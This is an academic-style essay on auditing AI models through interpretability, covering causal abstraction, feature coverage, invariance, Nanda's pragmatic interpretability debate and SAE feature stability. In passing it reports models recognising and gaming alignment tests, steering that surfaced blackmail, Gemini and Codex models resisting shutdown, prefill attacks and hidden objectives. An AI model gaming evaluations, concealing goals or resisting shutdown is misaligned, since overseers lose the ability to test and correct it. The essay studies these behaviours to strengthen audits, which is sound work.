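Researchers can also learn abstractions from data. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, observe that recent methods for doing this assume a fixed distribution of background conditions, which leaves them vulnerable when the environment changes. Their method looks for the abstraction with the smallest worst-case error across all distributions within a certain distance of the observed one. The distance reflects how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They prove bounds on the worst-case error and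 report experiments in which the method was robust to environmental shifts. An auditor who used it would still have to choose the distance, and the distribution in live purchasing might lie beyond it.

### Tracking, effect and coverage

Auditors cannot tell from a single accuracy score which part of a claim about V has failed. Three quantities help to distinguish the possible failures. Let e be an environment and Y the event that the assistant's output favours the vendor. The expression do(V high) means that the auditors intervene to set V to a high value, and do(V baseline) means that they hold it at its baseline.

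Tracking is P(V active | condition, e), the probability that V is active when the condition it supposedly represents is present. Here, the condition is that the vendor is among the options. The auditors can measure tracking by reading V, but they also need to know how often V is active when the condition is absent, because a feature that is always active has perfect tracking and carries no information about the condition.

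The effect of V on Y is P(Y | do(V high), e) − P(Y | do(V baseline), e). To estimate it, the auditors run the same requests with V high and with V at baseline, then compare how often the assistant favours the vendor.

Coverage is [P(Y | e) − P(Y | do(V baseline), e)] / P(Y | e), the share of the favouritism that disappears when the auditors hold V at its baseline. Epidemiologists use a fraction of the same form to estimate what share of the cases of a disease would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to one of its causes. Coverage is undefined in an environment where the behaviour never occurs, because the denominator is zero.

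Tracking and effect correspond roughly to two conditions that Millière and Buckner take from philosophical theories of representation. An activation pattern that represents something has to carry information about it and influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task. Coverage has no counterpart in their list. V could represent the vendor perfectly and influence every choice while other parts of the model produced most of the favouritism.

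Coverage is closer to a worry Joshi and colleagues raise about activation patching, the general practice of replacing some of a model's activations to see what changes. Patching can show that one set of components is sufficient to change a behaviour, but not that the behaviour would vanish without that set, because other pathways may also be sufficient. Joshi and colleagues add that necessity on a particular input is a counterfactual claim, which requires specifying what else stays fixed. Coverage requires less, because it is an average over an environment.

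Low coverage can mislead, just as an unchanged score after an ablation can. If two features are always active together and either can produce the favouritism alone, holding just one at baseline changes nothing, so each has zero coverage. Yet holding both at baseline might remove all the favouritism.

### The purchasing assistant in numbers

Suppose V is active exactly when the vendor is among the options, so its tracking is 1.00 everywhere. The assistant can also favour the vendor when it is not among the options, by bringing it up unprompted. Suppose also that a high V raises the probability of favouritism by the same amount regardless of other causes. The overall rate of favouritism in an environment is then the rate with V at baseline, plus V's effect multiplied by how often V is active.

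In each of the three tested environments, the probability of Y is 0.05 with V at baseline and 0.65 with V high, so the effect is 0.60. V is high in 75% of cases, so the overall rate of Y is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50. The coverage is (0.50 − 0.05)/0.50 = 0.90, which means that holding V at baseline removes 90% of the favouritism.

The company then lets the assistant buy things on its own. Most orders now start from stock levels instead of a list of suppliers, and V is active in only one sixth of them. Another part of the model has also begun to direct orders to the vendor. The probability of Y is 0.40 with V at baseline and 1.00 with V high, so the effect is again 0.60. The overall rate is again 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.60 = 0.50, but the coverage is now (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.20.

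Out of every 1,000 orders, 500 favour the vendor, and holding V at baseline still leaves 400. In the tested environments, the same intervention would have left 50. The company cannot detect this difference from the overall rate, which has not moved. Repeating the experiment on V would not reveal it either, because V still causes Y and the size of its effect is invariant at 0.60. Yet if the auditors told the company that suppressing V would nearly eliminate favouritism, the audit has failed, because that prediction depended on other causes staying rare.

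Both changes in purchasing contribute to the fall in coverage. If only the other cause had grown, with V still active in 75% of cases, coverage would have been 0.53. If only V had become rarer, coverage would have been 0.67. In that second case, coverage would have fallen only because fewer orders listed the vendor, and the way the assistant produces favouritism would not have changed. Coverage depends on the environment as well as the model, so auditors cannot measure it once and treat it as a fixed property of the feature.

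The constant effect of 0.60 depends on the strong assumption that the causes add up. With a baseline of 0.40 and an effect of 0.60, this means that V and the other cause can never both be enough to produce favouritism on the same order. It may be more natural to assume that they act independently and that either is enough. In the tested environments, V then produces favouritism in about 63% of the cases where other causes do not (0.60/0.95). If it does the same in purchasing, where other causes leave only 60% of orders unaffected, its effect drops to 0.38 and its coverage to 0.14, because V works as before but has fewer orders left to change. An auditor who reports that an effect is invariant should therefore say on what scale.

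### When only tracking fails

In a different version of the deployment, the other causes stay as rare as they were in the tests, and the vendor is among the options in 75% of orders. But the orders identify suppliers by numerical codes, and V no longer responds to the vendor's presence. It is active in 75% of orders whether or not they include the vendor.

V is still active in 75% of all orders, so if its effect is the same with or without the vendor on the list, only tracking has changed, and the effect remains 0.60, the overall rate 0.50 and the coverage 0.90.

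| | Tested environments | Purchasing with another cause | Purchasing with supplier codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| V active when the vendor is absent | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Y with V at baseline | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Y with V high | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Y overall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effect | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Suppressing V would work as well with supplier codes as it did in the tests, and V would still be more active in orders that favour the vendor than in others. But an employee who used V to find orders in which the vendor was an option would do no better than chance. The tracking figure of 0.75 seems respectable only if one ignores V's activity when the vendor is absent.

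It's also doubtful whether V still represents the vendor's presence in this environment. Millière and Buckner require that a representation be able to be wrong, so V could have that content and still give occasional false alarms. But here V carries no information about the vendor's presence, and the label the auditors gave it in the tests is now wrong.

### Finding causes by looking for invariance

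In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use invariance across environments to discover causes. The distribution of a variable Y, given all its direct causes, stays the same when someone interferes with anything except Y itself. They therefore test, for every set of candidate predictors, whether the distribution of Y given those predictors is the same in all environments, and keep only the predictors that belong to every set that passes. If their assumptions hold and each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the result contains no false causes with probability at least 1 − α.

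In one application, Peters and colleagues used data from experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in ordinary observations, although none of the experiments had disabled it. Once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of data. That makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

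In the linear version, Y equals an intercept plus a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. The predictors may have any distribution, and the researcher does not need to know how the environments came to differ. But the intercept, the weights and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every environment. Nothing may intervene on Y itself, and the main results assume that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

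If V is the only cause the auditors have measured, the vendor example violates these assumptions when another cause takes over. V's weight stays at 0.60, but the intercept rises from 0.05 to 0.40. A test of V alone would therefore reject V, even though it is a cause and its effect is constant. Adding the other cause to the set could restore invariance, but the auditors would have to find it first.

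Even that would not be enough with these numbers. The method also tests the empty set, which passes if the overall distribution of Y is the same in every setting. The overall rate is 50% in both settings, so the empty set passes. No predictor belongs to the empty set, so the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues construct similar cases in which changes cancel out, but regard them as untypical. If the rate in purchasing had been 55%, the empty set would have failed, given enough data.

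The auditors can intervene on V directly, so they don't need this method to learn that V is a cause. They need to know what will happen in purchasing, but the method's guarantee covers only the causes of Y in the environments that supplied the data. It identifies no causes from a single environment, because the empty set always passes, and none from the three tested environments in this example, because their figures are identical. Peters and colleagues also describe an extension that allows Y's mechanism to change in a few unknown environments. This helps researchers find the causes that operate in the other environments, but it doesn't predict what happens in the exceptions, and purchasing could be one of them.

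### Carrying an effect to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from a problem closer to the auditors'. Researchers have measured an effect by experiment in one population and want to know its size in another, where they can only observe. The effect is transportable if they can compute its size in the second population from the experiments, the observations and their causal assumptions.

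In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to apply its results to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can use

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z age, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in younger people and by 60 in older people. If half the people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 40 points. If three quarters of New Yorkers are older, it is 50 points in New York.

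The formula can go wrong if z is only a proxy for the variable that changes the treatment's effect. Suppose the researchers record language skill, which depends on age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. Skill levels might differ between the cities because New Yorkers are older, and then the average effect may differ too. Or the ages might be the same and New Yorkers might learn earlier, and then the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. The researchers cannot tell which is true from data on skill, treatment and recovery. An auditor who sorts requests by a feature runs the same risk, because the feature may be a proxy for something that changes V's effect.

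Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit in a selection diagram, a drawing of causes and effects with an extra marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A variable without a marker works the same way in both. If every variable has a marker, researchers can learn nothing about one population from experiments in the other.

When only tracking fails, the marker points at V. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that one can ignore such a marker when transporting an effect. New Yorkers might be more inclined to seek treatment, but a randomised trial removes the influence of people's choices on the result. Similarly, the auditors set V themselves when they measure its effect, so what would normally have activated V doesn't affect that measurement. They would still have to measure tracking again.

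When another cause takes over, the marker points at Y. The effect measured in the tests then need not hold in purchasing, because the new cause might interact with V. Pearl and Bareinboim note that further assumptions, such as additivity, can permit more transfers. The worked example assumed additivity from the start, so the auditors can carry over the effect of 0.60, but not the coverage. They could calculate the coverage without another experiment, but only from the assistant's records once it is in use. If V is active in one sixth of orders, it accounts for favouritism in 1/6 × 0.60, or 10%, of them. Since 50% of orders favour the vendor, the coverage is 0.20. However, somebody has to recognise favouritism in the records, which may be hard when the model conceals its objective.

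The method also requires enough background knowledge to place the markers. Joshi and colleagues hope transportability will explain when deliberate changes to a model generalise, but they leave open whether its criteria can predict this in advance.

Fixed weights provide part of the necessary knowledge. They ensure that every variable after the input follows the same rule in testing and deployment, so only the input needs a marker in a diagram of the complete network. The auditors can then apply the formula with z as the complete input, averaging V's effect over all possible orders, weighted by how often each will occur. But they don't know these frequencies, and they know the effect on an order only if they have run the model on it. They could shorten the calculation by grouping orders into types, such as routine restocking, but they would then be assuming that V has the same average effect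 on the restocking orders they never tried as on the ones they did.

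## Whether success on test tasks is enough

The auditors could set up tasks that resemble the deployment and see whether V helps with them, instead of assuming that V affects untried restocking orders the same way it affects the ones they tried. They would not need to determine what V is or draw a causal diagram of the assistant. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this approach in a December 2025 post, which other researchers soon disputed.

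### Proxy tasks and simple methods

A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that researchers use to check whether they are getting closer to a goal they cannot yet test directly. Nanda calls that goal a North Star. For example, researchers want future models to behave the same way whether or not someone is testing them. They can't experiment on future models, so their proxy task is to find a current model that behaves differently in tests and stop it from doing so. A proxy task is good if success on it would give researchers reason to believe they had made progress towards the goal.

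Nanda's main example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests fell to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how researchers told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user. They took the difference between the two sets of activations and subtracted this vector while the tests ran, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They knew little about how the model recognised tests, and SAEs did no better than this one vector.

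Nanda therefore advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). His team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team stopped without examining activations. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction.

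### Why the team changed course

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. They compared versions by how accurately each rebuilt the model's activations at a given level of sparsity, and found some that did better. But they could not tell how useful the improvement was. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but seemed highly unrealistic, and nobody knew how to infer from a smaller error what an SAE could do.

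The researchers learned more from proxy tasks. SAEs were useful for finding hypotheses they had not thought of, but Nanda reported that steering vectors and linear probes did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team had also expected probes built on SAE features to work better on new kinds of input, but they mostly did not.

The team also met obstacles to the older aim of reverse-engineering a whole network, such as self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for a part that researchers disable. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda is more cautious in the post, where he allows that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time and investment, but wants people to judge it by results on tasks, like any other approach.

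Some critics worry about what this would do to science. One commenter on the post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and thinks that looking for foreseeable benefits steers people away from important discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers Nanda with the history of Venetian glassmaking, because the changes in seventeenth-century Murano reminded Bau of the field today. Nanda suggests that researchers follow their curiosity for a period fixed in advance and then look for a task that would confirm what they found. His team aims for two weeks, but he expects the best length to vary. This dispute is mostly about how to make discoveries, whereas auditors who have already found V need to know how far to trust it.

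### Explanations as sources of predictions

Nanda accepts explanations that predict something, and he counts any falsifiable prediction drawn from a hypothesis as a proxy task. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. But he wants researchers to state the result in terms of behaviour. If steering with a vector makes a model blackmail people more often, he regards that as better evidence than a finding that some SAE element is causally meaningful and seems to represent evaluation awareness. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes a similar standard for the whole field, namely how far its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic approach as one of six research orientations and consider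 none of them preferable for every purpose.

The auditors could meet Nanda's standard by predicting which trial purchases will change when they suppress V.

In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended constructive empiricism, a view of science related to pragmatism. On this view, science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are true. A scientist can accept and use such a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things. Joshi and colleagues apply this to SAEs, arguing that a researcher can use SAE features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. Unlike the pragmatist about features, van Fraassen thinks there is a fact about the unobservable part, although science need not find it. His view also requires more than success on past tests, because the observable includes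 events that nobody has observed yet. A theory of V could fit every test so far and still not be empirically adequate, if its predictions for live purchases are wrong.

### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Suppose the auditors have two hypotheses about V. Either V responds whenever the vendor is among the options, or it responds to the vendor's name in the text. In shopping advice, code review and business planning, the name appears exactly when the vendor is an option, so both hypotheses predict the same activity on every test. They belong to the same equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that predict the same results on all the available evidence.

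A quantity is identifiable if every hypothesis consistent with the available evidence gives it the same value. V's tracking in shopping advice is identifiable because it is 1.00 under both hypotheses. Its tracking on orders that use supplier codes is not identifiable, because it is 1.00 if V responds to the vendor's being an option but 0 if V responds to the vendor's name. A few orders with codes would show which hypothesis is right, but another thousand shopping requests would not.

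What researchers can identify therefore depends on what they can do with the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that identifiability depends on how many kinds of explanation researchers allow. If the range is very flexible, many different explanations will fit about equally well. The paper traces a number of the field's failures to this problem and recommends showing the whole equivalence class of explanations, whereas current methods may report one arbitrary member of it.

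Two autoencoders can represent an input differently and still reconstruct it equally well. Let r be an encoder, q a decoder and T any transformation that can be undone, such as a rotation. If a researcher replaces r(x) with T⁻¹(r(x)) and has the new decoder apply T before q, the output is q(T(T⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)), as before. The reconstruction error is therefore the same, even if one version has separate coordinates for speech and music and the other blends them. The sparsity penalty in an SAE favours some versions over others, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries may still score about equally well.

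More varied data can shrink the class. In earlier work, Joshi and other researchers trained a type of autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts. They proved that, under their assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. A researcher can check the data for this before trusting a "sentiment" feature on a new topic.

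### The argument of Joshi and colleagues

In February 2026 Joshi and colleagues used these ideas to argue that interpretability cannot be wholly pragmatic. They agree with Nanda that reconstruction error and sparsity are poor guides to what a method has found, but disagree with him about what success on a proxy task can establish.

The argument starts from the premise that success on a proxy matters only if it tells researchers something beyond the proxy. Nanda can hardly deny this, since he chose the word "proxy" for tasks that stand in for something else, and he warns that people can optimise too hard for them. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The premise does not apply when the test task is itself the job, as with a monitor for a system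 already in use, but it does apply to an audit for a new deployment.

Their next premise is that success carries over only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. The work on Sonnet shows why this matters in practice. Several steering vectors stopped the model from saying that it was in a test but, unlike the successful vector, did not make it blackmail anyone. A researcher who scored the vectors only by what the model said about tests would have rated them all equally good.

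Nanda warns that a change in behaviour may be a side effect of the steering. The vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. He doubts that this happened with Sonnet, but a rise from 0% to 8% would fit both explanations. If the steering did have this side effect, subtracting the vector would not be an intervention on test awareness in Woodward's sense, because it would also affect behaviour by another route. Researchers using the same method on a well-behaved future model might then report misalignment that their steering had caused.

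However, the premise is too strong as a claim about what will happen. A method can work in a new setting by luck, even if nobody has ruled anything out. The evidence determines whether anyone had good reason to expect it to work, and a good reason does not always require an internal explanation. If the auditors test V on orders drawn at random from the company's records, they can estimate how it will perform on further orders from the same source without any theory of the assistant. The premise is convincing when the source of the orders changes, because the sample then no longer represents the orders V will be used on.

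Even then, the auditors need to rule out only rival hypotheses that make different predictions about the new setting. If two hypotheses about V both imply that suppressing it will work in purchasing, the auditors don't have to choose between them first. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different degrees of identification. To sort inputs into two classes, a researcher needs to identify a representation only up to changes that keep the classes linearly separable, but editing a piece of knowledge requires isolating its individual elements.

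Joshi and colleagues conclude that pragmatists assume the identifiability they hoped to do without. With the premises qualified in this way, the conclusion holds for any pragmatist who expects a method to keep working after a distribution shift. But only the answer to a practical question has to be identifiable, such as whether suppressing V will reduce favouritism in purchasing. The argument does not show that the auditors must find the model's true features, and Joshi and colleagues do not claim that it does.

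Joshi and colleagues also explain why a method that already works needs guarantees. They argue that researchers can use identifiability results to learn which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, and they acknowledge that people must ask whether the assumptions hold in deployment. They also grant that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the problem, and that nobody has yet confirmed that their framework can predict which shifts will cause failures before those shifts occur. A pragmatist could reasonably ask for that evidence before accepting their argument.

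### Proxies that include a shift

A pragmatist can respond by building the shift into the proxy task. Nanda already tells researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution. The auditors could develop their method for V on shopping advice and code review, then score it on business planning. If V's effect is 0.60 in all three, the method has passed a test that includes a shift. Someone who cares about invariance would run the same experiment and report the same number. Invariance then looks like one more measure of usefulness, alongside accuracy and cost.

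This objection is right about the measurements, but usefulness and invariance are different properties. An insurer could use yellow fingers to predict lung cancer, although the relation does not survive any intervention on the fingers. Conversely, a feature could have the same tiny effect in every environment and be useless. Invariance in Woodward's sense also covers changes that nobody has made, so a score on three environments is only evidence of invariance. The pragmatist can say the same about usefulness, since a company that buys an audit wants V to be useful next month. On either view, the auditor has to infer from the score how V will perform in a new environment.

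To choose a proxy that helps with this, the auditors need some idea of what could make V fail. Their three environments differ in topic, but all of them name the vendor, so none could reveal a failure caused by supplier codes. A pragmatist who asks only for success on "well-chosen" tasks hasn't said how to choose them, which is the hardest part of the problem.

An exchange in the comments on Nanda's post shows how people make this choice in practice. It concerns prefill attacks, in which researchers write the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. One commenter expects these attacks to work less well as models become more capable and start to look out for them, and suggests testing this now on models deliberately made aware of them. Someone replying prefers problems that arise naturally in real models, as more realistic, and doubts that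 open-ended exploration of artificial ones would yield findings that generalise. They disagree about which proxy is better, but each relies on a view about how future models will differ from present ones, and neither could get that view from a score on the proxy.

The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic turn but objects that Nanda's framework never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. Nanda advises researchers to keep looking for ways the two could diverge and to replace the proxy when they do. That is sensible, but trial purchases could keep producing good scores after live purchases had changed, and the auditors would not notice unless they also measured something in the live orders.

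### A record of success and a reason to expect it

Suppose two auditors, Anna and Ben, both find that suppressing V nearly eliminates favouritism in the three tested environments. Anna reports that it worked three times out of three. Ben reports the same figures and adds that the result depends on V being active when the vendor is an option and on other causes of favouritism staying rare. When the company announces that it will use supplier codes, Anna can only say that her method has worked in every test, while Ben can measure V on some coded orders before anyone relies on suppressing it. His report provides what Blanchard and colleagues call guidance, which is useful even if the measurement shows that V no longer works.

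A pragmatist might answer that Ben's reasons must also be judged by their track record. If auditors who state conditions predict failures no better than auditors who just count successes, stating the conditions adds nothing. This seems correct, and it brings the two sides closer, because anyone can turn Ben's conditions into predictions and test them as Nanda recommends. A pragmatist can then prefer Ben's report to Anna's on purely practical grounds, and cannot treat the two as equivalent just because their scores are equal.

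People still disagree about how much such predictions improve with understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after Nanda's post, defends the search for full understanding partly because knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. One commenter on it used to be more hopeful that a human explanation could be much more robust than pragmatic methods, but now thinks that self-repair makes this hard in practice. They still expect many of the ambitious research directions to carry over better to future systems that differ greatly from today's. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a middle position, in which researchers can use test tasks to bring out a behaviour, then examine the mechanism to learn whether success comes from a general ability or from shortcuts specific to the tasks.

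*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* suggests that researchers who judge their work by a metric may never collect this kind of knowledge. It argues that improving a score is different from understanding a model, and that researchers stop pursuing understanding once they use the score to decide which projects continue. One of its examples is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The method's developers warn that the describing model might make its own inferences and report structure that the activations do not contain. Ben faces a smaller version of the same pressure, because measuring when V stops working takes time and does not raise its score on the tasks where it already works.

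## Whether auditing needs features to be real

Ben's report gives the conditions under which suppressing V should work, but it would not satisfy a realist, because it does not explain why V should keep behaving as it did in the tests wherever those conditions hold. For the realist, the only adequate explanation is that V is part of how the assistant computes its answers and not a by-product of the auditors' methods.

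### The realist argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Auditors must extrapolate, because they test a model on some inputs and make claims about others.
- An auditor may extrapolate from a feature only if the feature is a unit that the model itself computes with.
- Auditing therefore needs real features.

The premise about extrapolation is true of nearly every audit that a company would pay for. The premise about units is more doubtful, though an example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim shows its appeal. "Jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures. Someone who has tested a thousand pieces of jade, all of them jadeite, has little reason to expect the same results from the next piece, which may be nephrite. V could be like jade if the auditors have given one label to two unrelated states of the model. If one state occurs in shopping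 advice and the other in purchasing, tests in shopping advice would be poor evidence about purchasing.

### Idle units and reliable mixtures

Under the premise, reality is necessary for extrapolation but not sufficient, because a real unit can have no effect in a new situation. In the neuron that computes max(0, v − u), v is clearly a real unit, yet raising it from 0 to 1 changes nothing when u is 1. Similarly, V was still part of the computation in purchasing, but its coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20 because another cause grew and fewer orders listed the vendor. Even with proof that V is real, the company would not know whether suppressing V will protect it.

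It also doesn't seem necessary for features to be real, because rough descriptions can be very reliable. No molecule in a gas has a temperature, but engineers use temperature to predict what the gas will do and can ignore the exact positions of the molecules. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward call this realization independence, meaning that the same large-scale relations hold across some range of changes in the small-scale details. They borrow an example from two physicists, who imagined that an engineer could model a bulldozer only by getting the theory of quarks right, in which case nobody could build a science of bulldozers.

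Suppose the assistant has two units for the vendor, one that responds to its software and one that responds to its hardware, and each order activates at most one of them. The auditors' V is the sum of the two. If a high value of either unit raises the probability of favouritism by 0.60, V's effect is 0.60 for any mixture of orders, and treating the two units as one introduces no error. If the software unit raises it by 0.80 and the hardware unit by 0.40, V's effect is 0.60 only when software and hardware orders are equally common. When 90% of the orders are for hardware, the effect is 0.44.

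V resembles temperature when the two units have equal effects and jade when they don't. It is a mixture in both cases, so extrapolation depends on whether the states it lumps together have the same consequences for the behaviour in question. Weinberger and colleagues call a variable ambiguous when different ways of setting it to the same value lead to different outcomes. They add that researchers can usually discover the ambiguity by experimenting on that variable, without a deeper theory. Here, the auditors could discover it by measuring V's effect separately on software and hardware orders.

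A realist can reply that a mixture whose parts behave alike should count as real. That makes the premise easier to defend, but whether V is real then depends on how V behaves as conditions change, which is what an auditor would already check under the invariance view.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The argument would also require auditors to find out which features are real, which is difficult. A successful probe is not enough to show that a feature is real. In a case from Joshi and colleagues, a probe identified parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

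Realism requires a set of true features for auditors to find. The weak version of this idea is that networks represent some properties as directions, and there is plenty of evidence for it, including the refusal direction. The strong feature hypothesis is that all of a network's computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If this is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* raised the hope that auditors could check such a catalogue for anything dangerous.

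Critics of the strong hypothesis, including some who work on SAEs, accept the weak version. They doubt that the world divides into simple concepts in only one way. For example, "dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. If a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, an SAE with room for more features could instead learn nine, one for each combination. At the extreme, it could learn one feature for every text in its training data, which would give a complete but useless set of features.

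A feature can also be a real part of a computation without having a meaning people would recognise. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who studied only the inputs on which the counter was active would struggle to interpret it.

The critics' most serious objection for auditing is that a system can act on knowledge or goals that it doesn't represent anywhere. They take this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that explanations that rely on explicit representations have to stop somewhere. If a chess player finds a legal move by consulting a mental copy of the board, something must still find the move on the copy. Similarly, a chess program might prefer one move because it searched thousands of continuations and found that the move led to better results on average.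 The program stores its choice, but it may have no component that represents the reason.

A hidden objective could consist of many small habits, with no state that represents the goal. The assistant might favour its vendor by listing it first and overlooking its delivery charges, for example. On the realist argument, auditors could not extrapolate about this favouritism because there would be no real feature to find. But they could still intervene on the habits and learn how far each one's effect persists.

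### How much SAEs agree

A random seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights. If a model had one true set of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should learn the same dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed that they often do not. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three models. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of what the model uses.

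This result counts against treating every feature from a single run as real, but a true set of features could still exist. A model might have far more features than an SAE has room for. If there were 400,000 and each run found 131,000 of them at random, two runs would share about a third of the features they found.

Other studies report more agreement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues measured a consistency of about 0.80 on language-model activations, using a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k most active features for each input. This score is hard to compare with the 30% because the two measure different things. Song, Muhamed and colleagues pair up the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible and average the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at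 right angles. Paulo and Belrose report the share of features that match. An average of 0.80 is compatible with different shares. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all the features would match at the common threshold of 0.7. If 60% of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, only 60% would match.

The two groups also disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than the older kind, which penalises total activity, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on artificial data generated from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, with three active at a time. The TopK SAE recovered the directions with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for the older kind. But they had given the TopK SAE the right dictionary size and value of k, which nobody knows for a language model.

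The choice of k can greatly affect how many features are stable across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with different seeds at each of three values of k on Pythia-70m, a small model. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64% of features were stable with k at 64 and 56% with k at 128, but only 3% with k at 256, where most of the dictionary was hardly ever active. Longer training also improved stability. All the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match.

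These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE simply reveals what is in the model. The model was the same at every value of k, so the difference between 64% and 3% comes from how the researchers trained the SAEs. A realist can answer that a badly adjusted microscope also shows different things on different days. That is fair, but an auditor then needs some reason to think the SAE is well adjusted, and agreement between runs is one of the few signs available.

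Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Many features were stable, appearing in nearly every run, while a smaller group was unstable and appeared in almost none. When the researchers deleted some stable features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2, its predictions became clearly worse. Deleting four times as many unstable features, to make up for their being active less often, did much less damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

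The directions of individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space each time, so the features were not just noise. Similarly, a map's axes can point north and east, or north-east and south-east, and the map can cover the same ground. Gerasimov and colleagues think that the choice of directions in an SAE is often arbitrary in this way. If so, a realist would do better to claim that the region is real than that the directions found by one SAE are.

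### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case so far for a single true set. They assume that a model's representation of a text x has the form

f(x) = Az(x),

where each column of A is a direction, z(x) lists how active each feature is, and at most K features are active on any text. They also require that f(x) contain enough information to recover z(x), and that texts combine the features in sufficiently varied ways. They then prove that the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No rival of the same general kind can describe every text exactly with fewer than K active features, and a rival with fewer directions in total needs at least 2K for some texts.

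They explain the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which would take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once both occur alone.

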